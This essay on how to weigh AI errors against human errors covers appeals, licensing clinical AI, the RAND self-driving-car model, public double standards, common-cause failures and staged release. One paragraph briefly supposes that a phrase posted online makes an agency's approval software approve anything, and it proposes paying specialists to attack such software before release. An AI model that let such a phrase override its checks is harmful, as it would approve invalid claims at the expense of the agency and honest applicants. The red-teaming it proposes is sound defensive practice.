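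Another is contestability. Someone refused a benefit by a system should be able to explain what it got wrong to a person with the power to change the decision. This requires a person to hear appeals after the decision, which can correct more errors than having a person review every case beforehand. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 200 of 10,000 applicants. A reviewer who checks every file and corrects 30% of these errors helps 60 people. If half the 200 appeal, and an official who hears their side corrects nine in ten of those errors, 90 people get their money. But the people least able to appeal still go without, so an agency might need to review some refusals even when nobody appeals.

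The strongest argument for human review is that it protects against failures nobody foresaw. A trial measures only the errors a system makes during the trial, not those a later faulty update might cause. Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases a month, and human review adds 20 errors a month because reviewers override good decisions more often than bad ones. Then an update makes 30% of decisions wrong. Without review, the fault goes unnoticed for a month and 3,000 people get a wrong decision, compared with 100 if reviewers catch it within a day. Review therefore prevents more errors than it adds only if such faults happen more often than about once in 12 years.

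The agency could protect itself at a small fraction of the cost by having people decide a random 2% of cases, about seven a day, without seeing the system's answer. They would normally disagree with the system now and then. After the bad update they would disagree about two or three times a day, so the agency would probably notice within a week. The same cases would keep people in practice at deciding without AI. But sampling is too slow where one wrong decision can kill someone, as with a drug dose. There, a person or an independent automatic check has to be able to stop each action.

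### Licensing clinical AI

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2026), Bressman, Shachar and colleagues suggest licensing clinical AI somewhat as states license doctors and nurses. A new doctor passes examinations, works under supervision, and then practises within a defined scope under a board that can take away the licence. An AI system would go through similar stages, and the amount of human review would change as evidence accumulated.

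Licensing suits chatbots better than device clearance does. Clearance relies on a device having a specific intended use and a predecessor with the same use, but a chatbot that can discuss almost any symptom has no obvious predecessor. A licence could allow the chatbot to adjust blood pressure medicine, for example, but not to treat chest pain.

Examinations would be the weakest part. They work for people partly because someone who can answer hard questions about medicine can usually also notice that a patient looks ill or has misunderstood a question. AI systems already answer hard medical questions very well, but they may not have these other abilities. A pass mark is also a fixed minimum, so passing doesn't show whether patients would do better with the AI than with their current care.

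The board could use the supervised stage to compare the AI alone with the supervised system. Doctors would record each override, and independent graders would later judge whether the doctor or the AI had been right, without knowing which had given each answer. If the overrides corrected more errors than they added, the board would keep the supervision. If they added more, it could let the AI work alone within that scope, with random checks. Before removing the doctor, the board could set a noninferiority margin, which would require that the AI alone be no worse than the supervised system by more than a stated amount.

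A licence for software differs from a doctor's in two ways that the board would have to plan for. First, an update can change how the system behaves, so the licence should cover a particular version, and each new version should at least be put through the tests the old one passed. Second, one licence could cover millions of patients, so suspending a dangerous system could close every clinic that relies on it on the same day, whereas suspending a dangerous doctor leaves a few thousand people to find another. The board might hesitate to suspend the system unless clinics had to keep enough doctors to take over.

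## Demanding perfection: the cost of waiting and the case for stricter standards for machines

A licensing board that fears having to suspend a widely used system may prefer to wait until the software is almost perfect. Meanwhile, errors by whatever the clinics use now continue to harm patients.

Suppose the current method causes 1,000 harms a year. A new system would prevent 10% of them in year 1 and 10 percentage points more each year, reaching 90% in year 9. If everyone uses it from the start, it prevents 100 + 200 + … + 900 = 4,500 harms in nine years. If the board waits for the 90% version, the system prevents only the 900 in year 9, so waiting results in 3,600 more harms.

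| The board requires the system to prevent | First year of use | Harms prevented in nine years | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 4,500 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 4,200 | 300 |
| 50% | 5 | 3,500 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 7 | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| 90% | 9 | 900 | 3,600 |

Raising the requirement from 10% to 30% results in few additional harms, because the early versions wouldn't have prevented many, but raising it from 70% to 90% results in another 1,500.

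A board that requires an AI system to cause no harm at all will never approve one. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes an absolute idea of safety, which allows no risk, from a relative one, which allows a low enough risk. It warns that rules based on the absolute idea could keep automated cars off the road entirely, since a car in traffic always carries some risk.

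### Two futures for self-driving cars

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting comes from RAND. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates yearly road deaths with and without self-driving cars. The user sets how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve and spread, whether owners can upgrade old ones, how much extra driving they cause, and how human driving changes.

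The researchers ran the model for 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them, for the United States:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale in | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
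| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the scenario where self-driving cars are introduced early, they are about 90% safer than today's drivers by 2035, when most people still drive themselves. Nearly perfect cars therefore probably save most of the 1.1 million lives. The mediocre cars of the 2020s matter mainly because introducing them lets the technology start improving and spreading 20 years sooner.

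Introducing the cars when they were 10% safer saved more lives in the long run under every combination of conditions that Kalra and Groves explored, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017). This result is weaker than it sounds because the model doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. It calculates what follows from the user's assumptions, and all 500 sets of assumptions could omit the same factor.

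RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles and had worked on Google's driverless car. It says that neither he nor the companies influenced the report. RAND also published the model, which is a better safeguard than this assurance because sceptics can run it with more pessimistic assumptions.

The choice has also changed since 2017. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. Waymo's robotaxis have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so a city deciding whether to admit them is considering a much larger improvement than 10%.

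### What could change the sum

The first calculation assumed that everyone switches to the new system at once. Suppose instead that 10% of people switch in its first year on sale and another 10% each year after that, always using the latest version. Over 18 years, a system introduced immediately prevents 10,950 harms and one introduced in year 9 prevents 4,950. With slow adoption, waiting therefore results in 6,000 additional harms instead of 3,600, because adoption also starts later. But if people trusted a nearly perfect system enough to switch to it all at once, waiting would result in only 1,950 additional harms.

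The calculation also used the same rate of improvement for a system in the laboratory as for one in use. Kalra and Groves expect cars to improve faster on the road. If a system without users improves by only five points a year, it reaches 90% in year 17, and waiting leads to 10,800 more harms than early release.

But improvement might stop, or start from a lower point than the board believes. Suppose the first version causes 20% more harm than the current method, and that figure falls by 10 percentage points a year. Immediate use adds 300 harms in the first two years and matches the current method in the third. Over nine years it prevents a net 1,800 harms, but people in the first two years bear the added harm and only people after year 3 benefit. If improvement stops in year 3, the added harm has no later benefit to offset it.

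The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen object to this trade in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They describe it as a transfer of risk between present and future road users, and ask how much to discount a future benefit that may never arrive. Their objection is strongest against cars that are still more dangerous than human drivers. It is weaker against Kalra and Groves's policy, which requires the cars to be 10% safer from the start, but only if someone can measure that 10%.

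Even a real 10% improvement may not come from the AI. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars with 10% fewer deaths than the cars people drive now, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking. The AI makes each car slightly more dangerous than it would be with a person driving, but the braking more than offsets this. A country could then save more lives by requiring the braking and leaving out the AI. Koopman and Widen also cite an estimate that early users of one automated driving feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

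The model includes a public backlash only as a slower spread of the cars. Groves told Transport Topics that if early deaths shocked an unprepared public, the technology might be put "on ice for 20 years" (*Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*).

In the worked example, immediate use prevents 23,400 harms over 30 years, and waiting for the 90% version prevents 19,800. If a scandal stopped all use for 20 years after year 1, and the system then came back at 90%, immediate use would prevent only 8,200. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of such a scandal is above about 24%, assuming the 90% version would never cause one.

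Starting in year 3 instead of year 1 would result in 300 more harms, but the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a 20-year ban from 10% to 7%. Kalra similarly told RAND that the right answer is probably somewhere between cars that are just better than average and cars that are nearly perfect.

Experience so far suggests that backlashes are smaller than Groves feared. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a woman in San Francisco in 2023. Other companies kept operating their cars after both incidents. A single fault that killed dozens of people might provoke a much stronger reaction, but no such fault has occurred yet.

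### What people demand of machines

Many people say they want self-driving cars to be far better than human drivers. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 873 Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving taxi would have to be for them to ride in it. Only 11% would ride in one that had 10% fewer accidents. If just 11% of people used the new system in the worked example, it would prevent 11 harms in its first year instead of 100.

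The median respondent also said that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving higher wanted safer taxis. Some of these high self-ratings could be accurate. If a tenth of drivers cause half of all accidents, the other nine tenths have 44% fewer accidents per driver than average, and they would be right to want a taxi at least that safe.

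A second survey, of 896 people, avoided this problem by asking about rank. The median respondent claimed to be a safer driver than 76% of Americans. Many people must have been wrong, because only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver.

Overconfidence should raise people's demands of a human taxi driver as much as their demands of a self-driving car, so the best evidence of a double standard comes from comparing the two. In a third study, on average, 1,925 online workers wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Telling people that most of us overrate our driving lowered their opinion of their own driving and their demands of human drivers, but had no detectable effect on their demands of self-driving cars.

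The questions were all hypothetical, and the third study took place in May 2018, when few people had ridden in a driverless car. People who see robotaxis every day may answer differently now. The top of the scale in the second survey also read "Only if it were 100% safe", which confuses a rank among drivers with perfect safety.

Medical staff also expect more of AI than of people. At a Copenhagen hospital, software that grades arthritis in knee X-rays misclassified its first patient, and the team that installed it began to wonder how many errors would be acceptable. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, report that employees of the radiology department would accept an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from people. If the department applied those limits strictly, it would reject software that errs on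 9% of X-rays and keep a reader who errs on 11%, resulting in 20 more errors per 1,000 X-rays. The survey covered one department and a low-risk task, so the gap could be different elsewhere.

In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, which covered eye doctors, skin doctors, radiologists and radiation oncologists, 64% said that AI for screening should outperform the average specialist, and 80% said the same of AI that supports a specialist's own diagnosis. It seems odd to demand more of software when a specialist will check its answer. Software that is only as good as the specialist can still help a lot if it makes different mistakes, though the clinicians may have thought it would be no use to them.

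People also seem to forgive machines less readily. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

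In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. But each change can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Letting people make changes is worth a small loss of accuracy only if they would otherwise ignore the algorithm.

People may care much less about who makes the decision when they choose between whole packages of care. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked combinations of features. The error rate and whether someone checked the result mattered far more to them than whether a person or an AI decided. Whether the checker was a person or an AI made almost no difference. Several patients wrote that nobody should use AI for this, but the rankings didn't reflect that objection.

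These results fit Fischhoff's point that people choose options rather than levels of risk. Asking people how many errors they would tolerate from AI encourages them to answer "hardly any", because fewer errors seem to have no downside. People may also not know how many errors to expect. The title of a representative German survey of 3,086 people gives its main result: *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction but accept even fewer errors*.

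A regulator needs to know what people demand of a system to predict how fast it will spread and whether a backlash is likely. But those demands don't show that a stricter standard is right. Someone who wants a taxi with 90% fewer accidents can refuse to ride in one with 50% fewer, without stopping others from using it. Pedestrians can't opt out this way, so they have a better claim to a say in which cars a city allows.

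### Costs that belong in the comparison

Some of the reasons people give for holding machines to a stricter standard are about harms that an average error rate leaves out. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer, mostly because they felt that making mistakes is human. Two of them gave a better reason, that an AI's mistakes are systematic and could be catastrophic, while one radiologist can miss only a few cancers in a day.

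Suppose people make errors in 3% of cases, independently of one another. An AI makes errors in 1%, but each year there is a 1-in-100 chance of a common-cause error, here a fault that makes every answer wrong all year. The AI's average error rate is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.99%

so it does better than people on average. In a service with 10,000 cases a year, people make about 300 errors and seldom fewer than 265 or more than 335. The AI makes about 100 in a normal year and 10,000 in a bad one.

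Ten thousand errors in one year can do more harm than the same number spread over a century. Suppose the health service can find and correct up to 500 errors a year before they do lasting damage. It can then correct all the errors people make, and all the AI's errors in a normal year. In the AI's bad year, however, 9,500 errors do lasting damage, an average of 95 a year over the century. The AI therefore does more lasting damage than people even though it makes fewer errors, so comparing them by lasting damage favours people without holding the AI to a higher standard.

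The result also depends on the yearly chance of the fault, which is very hard to measure. If it were just over 2%, the AI would be worse than people even on its average error rate. By the zero-event rule, ruling out a chance that high would take about 150 years of use without a fault. Engineers can do much more about how long a fault lasts. If the service finds the fault within a week, the bad year has about 300 errors instead of 10,000.

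In 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis for a fault of this kind after at least 13 had driven into freeway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026). The software could fail to recognise the zones and closed ramps, and US regulators said that every recalled car had the fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Human drivers also enter construction zones by mistake, but one driver's mistake doesn't mean that thousands of others will make it.

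An outside event can also make many cars fail together. In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out the traffic lights across a third of the city. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, explains that Waymo's cars treated the dark junctions as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and many cars stopped and waited. None crashed, and nobody was hurt.

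Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, thinks the coverage showed a double standard, because about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers. But those drivers cover far more miles than Waymo's cars, which drove roughly 550,000 miles a day in the spring of 2026. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers driving that far each day would kill about one person every five or six months. The fair comparison for that evening is between a tiny fraction of an expected death and several hours of blocked junctions. The blockage could still be the smaller harm, but it might not be in an earthquake, when ambulances need the same streets.

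People's errors aren't always independent either. A whole profession can learn the same wrong guideline and follow it for years. By assuming independence, the example makes people look better than they are. A good comparison would include a search for errors with a common cause in both people and AI.

Machines also make errors that no sober person would. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that tracked the front half of a jointed bus, ignored the back half, and crashed into the back half. Others drove into wet concrete or dragged fallen power lines down the street. Being hit by a robotaxi that misjudged the position of a bus is no worse than being hit by a driver who was asleep, though people find errors like the robotaxi's alarming. Robotaxis don't fall asleep or drink, and drivers doing so would look just as strange if we weren't used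 to it.

Strange errors matter in ways an evaluator can count. Drivers behind a robotaxi can't anticipate it braking for no visible reason, so they run into it more often, and the crash count should include those collisions. An AI that misses a large, obvious tumour may do more harm than a radiologist who misses a faint one, so the loss weights should reflect how advanced the missed cancers are. A strange error may also reveal a gap in what the system can recognise that makes failures in untested conditions more likely.

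Deliberate exploitation is harder to count, because a test on ordinary cases doesn't include people trying to cheat. For example, an agency's software might wrongly approve 1% of applications, while its staff wrongly approve 3%. If someone posts online a phrase that makes the software approve anything, and 5% of applicants use it to make invalid claims, the software's error rate rises to about 6%. The software becomes worse than the staff once about 2% of applicants do this. Staff can also be bribed or deceived, but a fraudster has to deceive each official separately.

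The agency can include this in the comparison by paying specialists to attack the software before release and estimating how many applicants would exploit the weaknesses they find. The estimate should rise as the system is used more widely, because a weakness in software that handles every claim in the country is worth far more to a criminal than one in a local pilot.

### Where a stricter standard is fair

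Counting harms properly doesn't settle who should bear them. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall says the car still may not be acceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same point about cyclists.

Rejecting the car would save 100 pedestrians but let 1,000 occupants die. The occupants, however, chose to travel by car and benefit from it, while the pedestrians would take on a new risk for the sake of other people's journeys. That is a good reason to add a condition, such as a limit on how much the risk to any group may rise, but not to demand a larger overall improvement. If a car cut occupant deaths from 3,000 to 300 but raised pedestrian deaths from 700 to 800, total deaths would fall by 70% and the pedestrians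 would still have the same complaint.

The new risk may also be concentrated in one area. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, and 11 were near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Koopman and Widen note that the district has one of the highest numbers of emergency calls in the country, which may explain the figure. A regulator could still ask companies to test elsewhere first, with little loss of safety.

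Unclear responsibility calls for a different condition. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its licensed driver is asleep, which the manufacturer had said was fine. The police arrest the driver. A lower error rate would make such cases rarer, but it wouldn't help this driver or the pedestrian's family. Koopman and Widen propose holding the computer to the same standard of negligence as a human driver and making the manufacturer responsible for its negligence. A regulator could require this before approving a car, however safe the car is.

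They also argue that a good record on average shouldn't excuse negligence in a particular case. A person who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". This is surely right as a rule about liability, but it doesn't mean a regulator should ban the car, just as nobody would ban surgery because one surgeon was negligent. The manufacturer should pay for the death and fix the fault, and the cars can stay on the road in the meantime if they are still safer than human drivers.

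The best argument for a stricter standard is that the evidence may be uncertain. Suppose early tests suggest that a system causes 10% less harm than people, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With no other information, there is about a 31% chance that it actually causes more harm. If the measured advantage were 40%, that chance would be about 2%. A regulator with thin evidence has good reason to ask for a large measured advantage. Once more data reduce the standard error to 5 points, a measured advantage of 10% is as convincing as 40% was before.

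This higher bar should fall as evidence accumulates. It should also apply to anything new, not only machines, since a new way of organising radiologists could fail for reasons nobody foresaw. It should apply to software more often because, as *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out, an update can introduce a serious fault into cars with a proven record.

But uncertainty alone doesn't justify waiting. If the system's true effect is as likely to be better than 10% as worse, adopting it reduces harm on average. Waiting makes sense if the regulator can learn something in the meantime, or if adoption would be hard to undo. A trial on a small number of cases is often the quickest way to learn, and it is also easy to stop.

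### Starting small

In a staged release, a regulator or company lets a new system handle a small share of cases and increases the share as the results come in. In the worked example, the system might handle 5% of cases in year 1, 15% in year 2, 40% in year 3 and all of them from year 4. The last column of the table shows the case in which the first version causes 50% more harm than the current method without anyone knowing.

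| Policy | Harms prevented in nine years, if the system works as expected | Extra harms in year 1, if it is secretly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | 4,500 | 500 |
| Staged release | 4,055 | 25 |
| Waiting for 90% | 900 | 0 |

Staging keeps about 90% of the benefit of full use and avoids 95% of the harm in the bad case. It also limits the effect of a common-cause error, because a fault that makes every answer wrong can affect only the cases the system handles, which is 500 out of 10,000 in the first year.

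The first stage can reveal a system that is much worse than people, but it can't confirm a small improvement. People would cause about 50 harms in 5% of the cases, and the bad version would cause about 75, a difference that the regulator would notice more than nine times in ten. A version that was 10% better than people would cause about 45, and a difference that small could easily be luck. The regulator would therefore have to allow the second stage without knowing that the system was better than people.

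*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) addresses how to decide on release before crash statistics exist. It recommends matching the safety target to the conditions where the car will drive, and checking whether pedestrians and other vulnerable people would face more risk. Between stages, a regulator could look at near misses and at how the company responds to its first failures.

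Stages can limit the conditions of use as well as the number of cases. Kalra compares self-driving cars with new human drivers, whom we allow on the road with fairly little skill because they need practice to improve. Many places also restrict when new drivers may drive and with whom. Similarly, after its cars entered the construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix but kept the cars running on ordinary streets. The first six incidents were in Phoenix in April and the other seven in San Francisco in May, so a rule that suspended freeway driving everywhere after the first few might have prevented the rest.

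Such a rule works best if the regulator sets it before the release, because once a company has thousands of customers, it will find reasons to continue. Until the last stage is over, a hospital also has to keep enough radiologists to return to the old method.

Someone has to bear the risk of the first stage. Passengers and patients can volunteer, perhaps in return for a lower price, but pedestrians can't. Rotating the early stages among districts would at least avoid testing every new version on the same residents.

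Some failures appear only when a system is large. During the San Francisco blackout, the cars sent more requests for help than the remote staff could handle. A fleet of 20 cars would probably not have overwhelmed them. A company can reduce the danger of a bad update by sending it to 5% of its cars first, but a blackout affects every car in the area, whichever version it runs. Before each increase in the fleet, a city could therefore require the company to run a drill that simulates a power cut, with all the cars asking for help at once, and to measure how long they block the road.
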